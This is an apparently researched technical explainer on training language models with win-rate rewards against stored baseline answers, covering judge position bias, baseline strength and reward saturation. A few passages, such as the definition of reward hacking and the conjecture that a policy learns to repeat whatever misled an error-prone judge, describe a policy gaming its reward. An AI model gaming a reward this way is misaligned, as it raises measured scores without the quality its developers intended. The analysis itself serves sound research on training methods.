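# Win-rate rewards against a fixed baseline answer, and what to do once the policy beats it

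## What a win-rate reward is and how it is computed

A win-rate reward is a number used to train a language model, based on how the model's answer compares with a stored answer to the same prompt. A judge, usually a second language model, compares the two answers. The reward is the judge's verdict, or the probability that the new answer is better. Developers use these rewards for essays, advice, role-play and other tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right.

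The model being trained is usually called the policy. The stored answer is called the baseline answer. In papers it is also called the anchor, the reference or the ground truth, although it is not guaranteed to be correct or even good.

### Reinforcement learning of a language model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and is updated to make high-reward outputs more likely. The form that made chatbots usable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model rates each one, and developers update the language model towards higher ratings. Lambert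 calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". A policy can raise its measured reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

The standard reward model is scalar: it takes one answer at a time and returns a score s. Its training data, however, consist of comparisons, so developers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability of winning. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

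P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The assumption is strong because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. Real judges need not follow this rule, and can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

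A raw reward does not yet tell the training algorithm what to do, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. What counts is the advantage, meaning how much better the reward is than expected for that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of the two common algorithms, estimates the expected reward with a critic, an extra network of about the same size as the policy, and limits how far one update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, called a group, and computes each answer's advantage from the group's own rewards:

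advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers have rewards of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.146, so the advantages are roughly −1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and 1.37. The update makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, because they depend only on the differences within the group.

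Both algorithms usually include a penalty for drifting from a frozen model, most often the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when the two models give every continuation the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while the two win-rate systems described below both used 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak.

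Papers call this frozen model the reference model, and many also call the baseline answer the reference. The KL reference model is a network whose probabilities are used to compute the penalty, while the baseline answer is text given to the judge. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses one symbol for the opponent in the comparison and another for the policy that anchors the penalty. One model can fill both roles, which makes them easy to confuse, but a developer can replace the baseline answers without changing the KL reference model, or the reverse. The reinforcement learning literature also uses "baseline" for the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts, such as GRPO's group mean, which is unrelated to the stored answer.

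### The reward, soft and hard

Write b for the baseline answer. The win-rate reward is

r(x, y) = P(y beats b | x)

and its average over prompts and over the policy's answers is the policy's win rate against the baseline. A policy that earns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts has a win rate of 60 percent on them. Zhang and Ranganath define win rate as this same average, except that their opponent may be a whole distribution of answers; one stored text per prompt is the simplest case. They also show how the quantity relates to ordinary RLHF. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, maximising the average scalar score amounts to maximising the average log-odds of winning. Log-odds can grow without limit, whereas a probability stops at 1.

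Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, use the soft form of the reward, a probability between 0 and 1. Their system, Pairwise-RL, gives the judge a prompt and two answers and asks whether one is better than the other, yes or no. It then reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words. It does this twice, with the answers in swapped order, and takes the mean:

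r(x, y) = ½ × (P("yes" when asked if y beats b) + P("no" when asked if b beats y))

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when the policy's answer comes first. With the baseline answer first, it gives "yes" 0.40 and therefore "no" 0.60. The reward is (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65.

When the two answers are identical, averaging over the two orders gives exactly 0.5, as it should for a tie. Both questions are then the same text, so the judge's probabilities are the same too. If a bias towards the first answer raises "yes" to 0.58, "no" gets 0.42, and the mean is 0.5. When the answers differ, the bias cancels only approximately, because it may be stronger in one order than in the other.

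A scalar reward model can also supply a soft reward. It scores the two answers separately, and the logistic function converts the difference into a reward, so a policy answer that scores 0.62 above the baseline gets 0.65. The order of the answers doesn't affect the reward, but the method still has every weakness of single-answer scoring.

The hard form of the reward records only whether the policy's answer wins, ties or loses. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this form to train models for long-form writing, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, writes a short explanation before naming the winner. The average of these rewards is still a win rate, with ties counted as half a win. However, an answer that the judge finds slightly better earns the same reward as one that is better in every respect.

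Whether the soft form is more informative depends on how the judge works. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRC* that the probabilities often collapse when the judge reasons before it decides. Once a judge has written a paragraph on why answer A is better, it names A with near certainty, and the soft reward becomes a hard one. A developer can remove the reasoning, as Pairwise-RL in effect does with its yes-or-no question, or sample several reasoned verdicts and average them, which multiplies the number of judge calls.

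PPO adds a complication because its critic has to predict a reward that depends on how strong the baseline answer is, and the policy never has that answer in its input. Xu and colleagues tried the critic with and without access to the baseline answer. The model trained with access scored higher in five of six skill areas (39.5 against 36.8 in reasoning, 18.9 against 15.8 in coding) and slightly lower in instruction following. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, since the version without it also relied on a scalar model distilled from the judge, and Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to that distillation. GRPO avoids the problem because all answers in a group are compared with the same baseline answer, so the group mean already reflects its strength.

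### Position bias

The order in which the answers appear affects judges' verdicts, sometimes strongly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict failed to reverse when the two answers were swapped. Across 1,120 pairs, this happened 25.3 percent of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2 percent for Llama 3 8B. Long texts seem to be no easier. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7 percent of pairs in one set of long-form answers. These are small or older models, and a stronger judge may do better, but cheap judges are attractive in training because every answer needs a verdict.

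One way to reduce position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, as Pairwise-RL does. Xu and colleagues also trained their judge on both orders of every pair and added a small penalty for inconsistent verdicts, but some bias remained. On prompts unlike its training data, the judge agreed with human labels 74.4 percent of the time in one order and 70.5 percent in the other, and the averaged verdict also reached 74.4 percent. On the other two test sets, averaging beat both single orders by about one percentage point. The accuracy gain is modest, and the stronger argument for averaging is that the reward keeps a fixed meaning, with 0.5 standing for a tie.

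Lei and colleagues halve the cost of judging by always putting the policy's answer second, so each answer needs only one judge call. They cite the finding that judges favour the first answer, which means the policy has to write something good enough to win from the less favoured position. The saving was small in their case, because a full training run used about $54 of judge calls, alongside 24 hours on eight GPUs. It would be larger with a more expensive judge or several answers per prompt.

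With this method, an answer exactly as good as the baseline earns less than 0.5 on average, so the win rate in the training log understates how well the policy is doing. The method also requires knowing which slot the judge disfavours. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports judges with the opposite bias. Among pairs from a summarisation dataset where a judge chose the same slot twice, GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot 91 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always; DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 64 percent of a much smaller number of cases. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, Writing-RL's arrangement would give the policy an advantage instead of the intended handicap.

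Anyone who copies the arrangement should therefore first run a few hundred pairs in both orders, with the judge and the kind of prompt they intend to use in training. The kind of prompt matters because, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, order sensitivity also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Judging in both orders is safer for a win rate that will go into a report or decide when to stop a run.

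### Why compare instead of scoring

Scoring one answer at a time is simpler and needs no stored answers. The main complaint against it is poor calibration. Xu and colleagues argue that scalar scores mean different things on different prompts, so the algorithm can misinterpret their size, whereas a judge comparing two answers only has to pick the better one. Lei and colleagues add that single-answer grades vary a lot between runs and poorly distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points to subjective tasks such as role-play, where an absolute quality score is hard to define at all.

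A judge that ranks answers better does not necessarily train a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a comparing judge on the same preference data, and the comparing judge was clearly better at ranking answers. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used its probabilities as a reward, with an answer from the current policy as the opponent. The resulting policy scored 31.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 30.5 percent for the policy trained with the scalar model. With larger reward models, the scores were 35.8 and 33.2 percent. Xu and colleagues found a gain of similar size on a 70-billion-parameter model, where Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests and ordinary PPO with a scalar reward model scored 50.9.

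Writing-RL contains the most direct test of the two kinds of reward. Lei and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned for writing, and trained it once with grades for single answers and once with comparisons against answers by Qwen-Plus. The starting model scored 83.71 on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks graded by a separate model. Training with single-answer grades raised the score to 84.50, and training with comparisons raised it to 86.98. The improvement from comparisons was about four times as large, 3.27 points against 0.79, and the spread between repeated evaluations was no more than a quarter of a point.

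That difference is clear, but it does not show that the comparison format caused it, because only the judge in the comparison arm saw a strong answer. Seeing what a good answer to the prompt looks like might improve a numerical grade just as much. An experiment that showed the judge the Qwen-Plus answer and still asked for a grade would separate the two explanations. The spread also covers only repeated evaluations, not variation between training runs. The advantage did not carry over to LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, where Lei and colleagues report 31.6 for a model trained with single-answer grades and 31.8 for their full method.

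The case for comparing answers is reasonable, though less settled than the WritingBench figures suggest, and it depends partly on the choice of baseline answer. The judge compares each new answer with this stored one, so the reward reaches its maximum when the policy wins every comparison. A policy that starts out level with its baseline has a win rate of about 50%, which can only double. If training works, the policy will come to win nearly every comparison, which raises the question of what it can still learn from the reward.

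## Choosing the baseline answer

The baseline largely determines how soon the policy wins nearly every comparison. A developer has to decide where the stored answers come from, how strong they should be relative to the starting policy, how consistent their quality should be across prompts, and how many to store for each prompt. Xu et al. and Lei et al. both trained policies against baselines of different strengths, and in both studies the highest-rated answers did not produce the best policy.

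### Where the answers come from

The obvious source of a baseline answer is a skilled human writer. Xu and colleagues consider a manually written answer ideal, but reject it because annotation would limit the number of training prompts. Existing human texts cost less, but their quality varies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares a policy's stories with popular Reddit stories on the same prompts to validate the policy, but doesn't use the comparison as a reward.

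Xu and colleagues sample their baseline answers from the starting policy, the fine-tuned model with which reinforcement learning begins. This needs no annotation, and the baseline answers come from the same distribution as the policy's own, at least early in training. Xu and colleagues expect this similarity to make the judge more reliable.

Lei and colleagues also collected answers from four larger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The API fees came to about $600, including $376 for Claude and $28 for Qwen-Plus. Qwen-Plus was the cheapest of the four and the best baseline they tested.

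A developer with several candidate answers for each prompt can choose the baseline by running a tournament among them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this approach for open-ended tasks. After training a judge, the developers used a Swiss-round system to find the most suitable reference answer for each prompt. This system pairs answers with similar records, so ranking them takes far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. During training, the policy's answer receives a reward of 1 if it is better than the reference, 0 if it is similar and −1 if it is worse, which is the usual hard reward on a different scale.

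The right source also depends on what the comparison is for. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses it to check that answers stay as helpful as they were before training. The base model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether the policy's answer is better. A baseline at the starting level suits this check. If the comparison is the main reward, the developer usually wants a baseline that leaves more room for improvement.

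The judge prompt's description of the baseline can also matter. One prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the policy's answer as one "that may need improvement" and the baseline as "a high-quality reference answer". Such labels may bias the judge towards the baseline, which would make the baseline harder to beat without improving it. The judge prompt in Writing-RL avoids this by calling the two writers assistant A and assistant B.

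Some systems don't store a baseline answer. One scheme in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks a random answer from the current group and compares the others against it.

### Selecting the best of several samples

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of baseline strength, using a small in-house model. For each prompt, they sampled n answers from the starting model, scored them with a scalar reward model and stored the highest-scoring one as the baseline, a method called best of n. For one set of baselines, they stored the lowest-scoring of five answers instead. They trained a policy against each set with Pairwise-RL and tested it on six skills.

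| Baseline | Overall | Instruction following | Reasoning | Language | Math | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 59.5 | 36.2 | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| Single sample | 39.2 | 37.8 | 37.4 | 57.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 18.6 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 61.0 | 37.0 | 58.4 | 16.6 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 60.8 | 36.7 | 59.8 | 15.9 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 | 62.2 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 16.7 |
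| Best of 30 | 41.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 | 62.5 | 37.3 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 59.2 | 16.1 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 61.6 | 38.2 | 58.9 | 16.7 |

The overall score rises with n up to 30 and then falls slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the room a good baseline leaves for the policy to go from losing to winning, rather than just winning by more.

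The worst of five answers made a better baseline than a single random one, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its being more consistently mediocre. A single sample may be unusually good on one prompt and poor on the next, so a reward of 0.6 represents different levels of quality on different prompts. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the lowest of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and varies about a third less than a single draw.

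The best of five varies as little as the worst, so the two should be about equally consistent and differ mainly in strength. The worst of five scored 40.1 overall and the best scored 40.7, both above the single sample's 39.2. If we take these scores at face value, consistency mattered at least as much as strength. Consistency may matter less under GRPO, where the group mean already reflects the baseline's strength, than under PPO, which Xu and colleagues used.

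They also directly measured strength, as the rate at which an ordinary sample from the starting model beats the baseline, and evenness, as the variance of the baselines' win rates across prompts. The final policy was worse when the baselines were weaker or less even. But a larger n tends to make the baselines both stronger and more even, so these measurements cannot fully separate the two effects.

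Xu and colleagues attribute the decline above n = 30 to the scalar reward model that selects the answers. The more samples it scores, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a scoring error. Extra samples also add little at that point. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, going from 5 to 30 samples raises the expected top score by about 0.9 standard deviations, while going from 30 to 50 raises it by only 0.2.

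The differences are small, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars. All eight overall scores lie within 2.5 points of each other, and the best of 30 and the best of 50 differ by only half a point. Skills also respond differently to n. Between n = 30 and n = 50, reasoning drops by 3.4 points while math and instruction following improve by about one point each. Coding is best with the single random sample. The table supports choosing from several samples, perhaps 10 to 30, but it does not show that 30 is best. A larger n would probably work with a more accurate scoring model, while a poor one might cause problems at a smaller n.

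### When the baseline is too strong

Baseline answers from a stronger model can be far beyond the policy's reach, unlike answers from the starting model, which the policy could already produce before training. Lei and colleagues tested four fixed sets of baselines on their 7-billion-parameter writing model, which scored 83.71 on WritingBench before reinforcement learning.

| Baseline answers | Score after training | Change |
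|---|---|---|
| The starting policy's own | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| Best available for each prompt | 82.51 | −1.20 |

According to Lei and colleagues, weak baselines such as the policy's own answers quickly saturate the reward and halt progress, while very strong ones make rewards rare and destabilise training. Their scores support the claim about strong baselines much better than the claim about weak ones. Using the policy's own answers instead of Qwen-Plus's lowered the score by 0.18 points, less than the 0.23-point spread between repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus run. If saturation did halt progress, the policy had already made nearly all of its gain by then. Lei and colleagues trained for about 400 steps, and a weak baseline might lower the score more in a longer run.

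It is also unclear how much stronger the Qwen-Plus answers were. Qwen-Plus scores 77.62 on WritingBench, six points below the starting policy, which had already been fine-tuned for writing. Qwen-Plus may have been ahead on the training prompts, because the policy did comparatively badly on them. Still, comparing these two baselines may not be a good test of a weak baseline against a strong one.

On the training prompts, Lei and colleagues' grader gave the starting policy an average of 78.84 points and the best competing answer 9.16 points more. As a deliberate handicap, the policy's answer was also always placed second in each comparison. Wins must have been scarce, and Writing-RL uses a hard reward, so every loss earns 0, however close. PPO's critic soon learns to predict 0, which leaves losing answers with almost no advantage, so only the rare wins change the policy much.

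Scarce wins would explain why a policy learns little, but not why it gets worse. A likely reason is that many of the recorded wins were mistakes by the judge. Suppose the policy's answer is really better in 2 percent of comparisons and the judge is wrong in 10 percent. The judge then records a win in 11.6 percent of comparisons, and about five out of six of those are errors. The policy would mostly learn to repeat whatever misled the judge, and a KL penalty as weak as Writing-RL's would do little to stop it. This is a conjecture, but the assumed error rate is modest, given that Qwen-Plus, the judge in these runs, agreed with human judges 75 percent of the time.

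Under GRPO, if all the answers in a group lose, their rewards are identical and every answer's advantage is zero. With eight answers per group and the same chance of winning on every prompt, this happens in 85 percent of groups at a win rate of 2 percent, in 43 percent at a win rate of 10 percent, and in 17 percent at a win rate of 20 percent. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes all-losing groups more common than these percentages.

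This seems to conflict with Pairwise-RL, which got good results using the best of 30 answers as the baseline. If the judge fully agreed with the model that selected the baselines, a new answer from the starting model would beat the best of 30 only once in 31 attempts. Judges and scoring models disagree often enough to make the actual rate higher, but the policy must still have lost most comparisons at first. The soft reward probably explains why training still worked. An answer with a 25 percent chance of winning gets a higher reward than one with a 5 percent chance, so the policy can learn from comparisons it is likely to lose.

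### Choosing prompts with room for improvement

A baseline's relative strength varies with the prompt, so the choice of prompts matters too. Lei and colleagues have the policy and the four larger models answer every prompt, and a grading model scores the answers on several criteria. They drop prompts on which all four larger models score badly, since these are often faulty or too difficult. From each of two writing datasets, they then keep the 1,500 prompts where the best larger model outscores the policy by the most.

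Choosing prompts with a large gap between the policy's score and the best answer's score is different from choosing hard prompts. If the policy scores 60 and the best answer scores 64, the prompt is hard, but there is little evidence that the policy could do better. A prompt where the policy scores 70 and the best answer scores 85 is easier and has more room for improvement.

Lei and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen-Plus baselines. Training on all prompts raised the WritingBench score from 83.71 to 85.91. Choosing the prompts with the lowest policy scores gave 86.29, and choosing by the gap gave 86.98. Choosing by the gap therefore beat using all prompts by about one point, which is several times the spread between evaluations. Its advantage over choosing the lowest-scoring prompts is less certain because the two methods produce similar training sets, with average gaps of 9.16 and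 8.18 points.

The best answer is hardest to beat on the prompts with the largest gaps. A developer can therefore use the best answer to identify a promising prompt and still choose a weaker answer as the baseline. Lei and colleagues keep a ranked list of answers for every prompt, which makes this easy and lets them move to stronger baselines during training.

### How many answers to store

With one baseline, a hard reward has only three levels, for a win, a tie or a loss. Wang and colleagues store eight answers per prompt from a frozen model and reward the policy's answer in proportion to the number it beats, which gives the reward nine levels. Storing several answers also makes the reward more even, because one unusually good or bad baseline can change the count by only one.

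Wang and colleagues varied the number of stored answers and found substantial gains with as few as 8 or 16. With 256, performance levelled off or declined slightly. They suspect that a large set of samples from one model contains many near-duplicates. Duplicates would explain the levelling off, but they alone should not make the policy worse, so the slight decline may be noise.

With the smaller of the two judges, the eight-answer method reached 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 31.4 percent for the soft reward with one opponent. Giving the single-opponent method the same number of judge calls raised its score only to 32.8 percent, so extra computation explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from the number of opponents or from their source, since the single opponent came from the current policy and the eight came from a frozen model. Wang and colleagues argue that a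 frozen source is itself an advantage. If the opponent improves along with the policy, the same answer earns a lower reward later in training.

Baseline answers are easy to store, but judging against several of them may take substantial compute or money. Wang and colleagues generated their baselines in about one hour on 16 GPUs. Judging eight policy answers against eight baselines takes 64 calls per prompt, instead of eight with a single baseline. The team ran eight copies of the judge in parallel with training, which kept the total time at 10.6 hours, almost the same as for the single-opponent method. For a developer who pays for each judge call, using eight baselines per prompt would raise Writing-RL's judging bill from about $54 to roughly $430.

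The stored answers can vary in strength. A set ranging from mediocre to excellent should give the policy some wins at the start and some losses later, but Wang and colleagues drew all of theirs from one model and did not report testing mixed strengths.

### Measuring the starting win rate

A developer can check whether a baseline is suitable before training begins. About 300 randomly chosen training prompts are enough for a first estimate. The starting policy writes eight answers to each prompt at the temperature planned for training, and the training judge compares each answer with the baseline answer in both orders. The average win rate should then be accurate to within about six percentage points, even in the worst case. If training will use only one order, the developer should also calculate the win rate for that order, because the policy's rewards will come from that order alone.

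An average win rate of 50 percent may mean that the policy is level with the baseline on every prompt, or that it always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the rest. In the second case, the policy would learn nothing under GRPO with a hard reward. The developer should therefore also count the prompts on which all eight answers win or all eight lose, and check how much the win rate varies between prompts.

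For a hard reward and a single baseline, a starting win rate of 20 to 50 percent seems reasonable. This range is a judgement, because neither Xu and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues varied the starting win rate on its own. At 20 percent, most groups of eight still contain a win. A policy wins around 50 percent of the time against its own samples, which worked almost as well as any other baseline in Writing-RL. The best-of-30 result suggests that the developer can probably start lower with a soft reward.

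If the win rate is too low, the developer can take the baseline answer from a weaker model, choose a lower-ranked candidate, or use the best of 5 or 10 samples from the starting policy. If it is too high, taking the best of more samples or using a stronger model will lower it. The developer can also choose an easier baseline for prompts where every answer loses and a harder one for prompts where every answer wins, which makes win rates more even across prompts. After these changes, the developer should measure again with newly sampled answers, because some prompts will have looked too easy or too hard by chance.

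A few dozen of the selected baselines are also worth reading. If the top-scoring answers are mainly the longest or the most heavily formatted, the scoring model is probably selecting for its own errors, and a smaller n is safer. Some answers from a different source should stay out of training for testing the policy later.

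## Why the training signal fades as the win rate nears 100 percent

If training works, the win rate won't stay at a suitable starting level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained a model for open-ended conversation, using GRPO and one fixed baseline answer per prompt. Nearly all the policy's answers beat the easiest baselines before training began, and nearly all beat the answers from mid-sized models by the end. At that point the reward is saturated, which means it hardly separates better answers from worse ones. Soft and hard rewards lose their signal in different ways, but the same expression, p(1 − p), describes both.

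### The slope of a soft reward

Suppose the soft reward is p = σ(d), where d is the policy answer's lead over the baseline answer in score. Differentiating gives the slope:

dp/dd = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² = p(1 − p)

The slope is the extra reward per unit of lead for a small improvement in the answer. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same small improvement adds about 25 times as much reward at 0.5 as at 0.99. Larger improvements also add less reward as p rises. Half a point of extra lead raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.62, from 0.95 to 0.97, or from 0.990 to only 0.994.

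The formula also applies to a judge that gives probabilities for "yes" and "no", with d as the log-odds. If the judge is overconfident, the reward can saturate even when the policy is barely ahead. Reflection's developers tried a reward based on the judge's preference logits, the raw outputs behind its probabilities. During training, it gave nearly the maximum reward to answers only slightly better than the baseline, or no better at all. A five-level verdict, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, worked better.

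### Groups in which every answer wins

A hard reward has no slope, because a win earns 1 however narrow. The policy can learn only from differences between winning and losing answers. Leaving ties aside, if the policy wins on a prompt with probability p, the mean reward is p. The mean squared reward is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p), the same expression as the slope of the soft reward.

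Under GRPO, the policy learns no more from a group in which every answer wins than from one in which every answer loses, because in both cases the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *TRCA* (2026) sets the advantages to zero in this case, which avoids amplifying numerical noise. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, leaving only the KL penalty if there is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

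A group of G answers is uniform if all of them win or all of them lose. The probability of this is

P(uniform) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Win rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

At a win rate of 80 percent, most groups of eight answers still contain a loss. At 95 percent, two-thirds of the groups contain only wins, so the policy learns nothing from them. At 99 percent, that share rises to more than nine in ten.

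Storing several baseline answers per prompt delays this, because the answers in a group all get the same reward only if they beat the same number of baselines. With eight answers, eight baselines and a 95 percent chance of winning each comparison, if the comparisons were independent, the answers would win all 64 only 4 percent of the time. The comparisons are not independent in practice, because an answer that beats one baseline will probably beat the others too.

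### What an average win rate hides

The table assumes that every answer wins independently with the same probability. Independence is reasonable within a group, because the policy samples each answer separately. But it is unreasonable to assume the same probability for every prompt, so the table understates the problem for a whole training set.

Suppose the average win rate across a training set is 80 percent. If the policy wins 80 percent of the time on every prompt, 17 percent of groups of eight are uniform. If it wins 99 percent of the time on three-quarters of the prompts and 23 percent on the rest, 72 percent of groups are uniform. The formula is convex in p, so any variation in win rate between prompts raises the share of uniform groups above the table's figure for the average.

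*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) measured this effect in a GRPO run on maths problems, with groups of 16. Of 600 groups, 234 (39 percent) had uniform rewards. If the model had succeeded at its average rate on every problem, the expected share would have been less than 2 percent. Most problems were instead either easy for the model or too hard for it.

A program checked the answers in that run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the closest measurement with a language model comparing answers. That model was trained as a judge with GRPO, and in 78 percent of groups, every sampled verdict picked the same side. These figures show how common uniform groups can be, but they do not predict the share for a policy trained against a baseline answer, because that share depends on the baseline and the prompts.

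The order of the answers adds to the variation. Reflection fixed the order for each prompt so that every answer in a group faced the same position bias, which prevents false differences within the group. However, prompts where the policy's answer is in the favoured position will probably saturate sooner.

A high win rate can also hide weaknesses when the judge combines several criteria into one verdict, so a policy that wins 95 percent of its comparisons may still have much to learn. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that score several criteria and combine the scores. Easy criteria such as fluency and formatting saturated early, while harder ones still had room for improvement, so a polished answer could earn a high reward despite missing a decisive requirement. Giving saturated criteria less weight as training went on raised average benchmark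 scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weighting.

### When the remaining losses are mistakes

Suppose the policy's answer is always better than the baseline, and the judge gets a random 5 percent of verdicts wrong. The logged win rate will be 95 percent, and further training cannot raise it. About a third of groups of eight sampled answers will still contain at least one loss. All of these losses are judge errors, so the reward differences that GRPO learns from within those groups are noise.

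A policy that sometimes really loses has the same problem to a lesser degree. With the same error rate, the figures are:

| True win rate | Win rate in the log | Share of recorded losses that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 77% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

Once the policy's true loss rate has fallen to the judge's error rate, half of the recorded losses are judging errors. Very strong baselines cause the reverse problem, where most of the recorded wins may be errors.

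GRPO gives a lot of weight to a verdict that wrongly marks a winning answer as a loss. In a group with seven wins and one loss, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each winning answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 = +0.38, and the losing answer gets (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65. In an evenly split group, every advantage is +1 or −1. One mistaken verdict thus produces the advantage with the largest magnitude in the batch and trains the policy to avoid an answer that was better than the baseline. Larger groups are less likely to contain only wins or only losses, but they give a single loss even more weight. With 16 answers, its advantage is −3.87.

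Purely random errors waste computation and make training less stable, but they tend to cancel over many updates because they are equally likely to affect any answer. Systematic errors push the policy in a consistent direction. If a judge wrongly rejects short answers more often than long ones, short answers will make up most of the remaining losses, and the policy will learn to write longer answers.

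Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, found evidence that random error may be the smaller part of a judge's error. They trained a judge for creative writing and took a majority vote over its repeated verdicts. On one set of writing comparisons, eight votes raised accuracy from 57.5 to 59.2 percent. If each verdict had been independently right 57.5 percent of the time, eight votes would have reached about 66 percent. Most of the judge's disagreement with the human labels was therefore consistent across verdicts, either because the judge had systematic biases or because the labels were debatable.

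### Dividing by the standard deviation

For a soft reward, GRPO seems to solve the flat-slope problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9940, 0.9955, 0.9965 and 0.9980 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, although the differences within the first set are a hundred times smaller.

Raychev and colleagues show that this cancellation is not exact when an implementation adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation, as many do to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying every reward in a group by c then has the same effect on the advantages as replacing ε with ε/c, so the constant matters more when c is small. With ε = 0.0001, the advantages for the four rewards near 1 would be about 6 percent smaller.

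The division restores the size of the signal but also enlarges the noise. Suppose differences in quality give the answers' leads a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reward. At p = 0.5, quality differences give the rewards a standard deviation of about 0.125, far more than the noise. At p = 0.99, they give only 0.005, half as much as the noise. After the division, the advantages are as large as before, but noise accounts for about 80 percent of their variance.

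How much the signal-to-noise ratio falls as the win rate rises depends on where the noise enters. As the logistic function flattens, noise in the scores shrinks in proportion to the signal, so the ratio stays the same. Rounding the final probability adds noise that does not shrink. The noise from averaging K sampled verdicts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the win rate, and shrinks more slowly than the logistic function's slope. To keep the same ratio at a win rate of 0.99 as at 0.5, a developer would need about 25 times as many verdicts.

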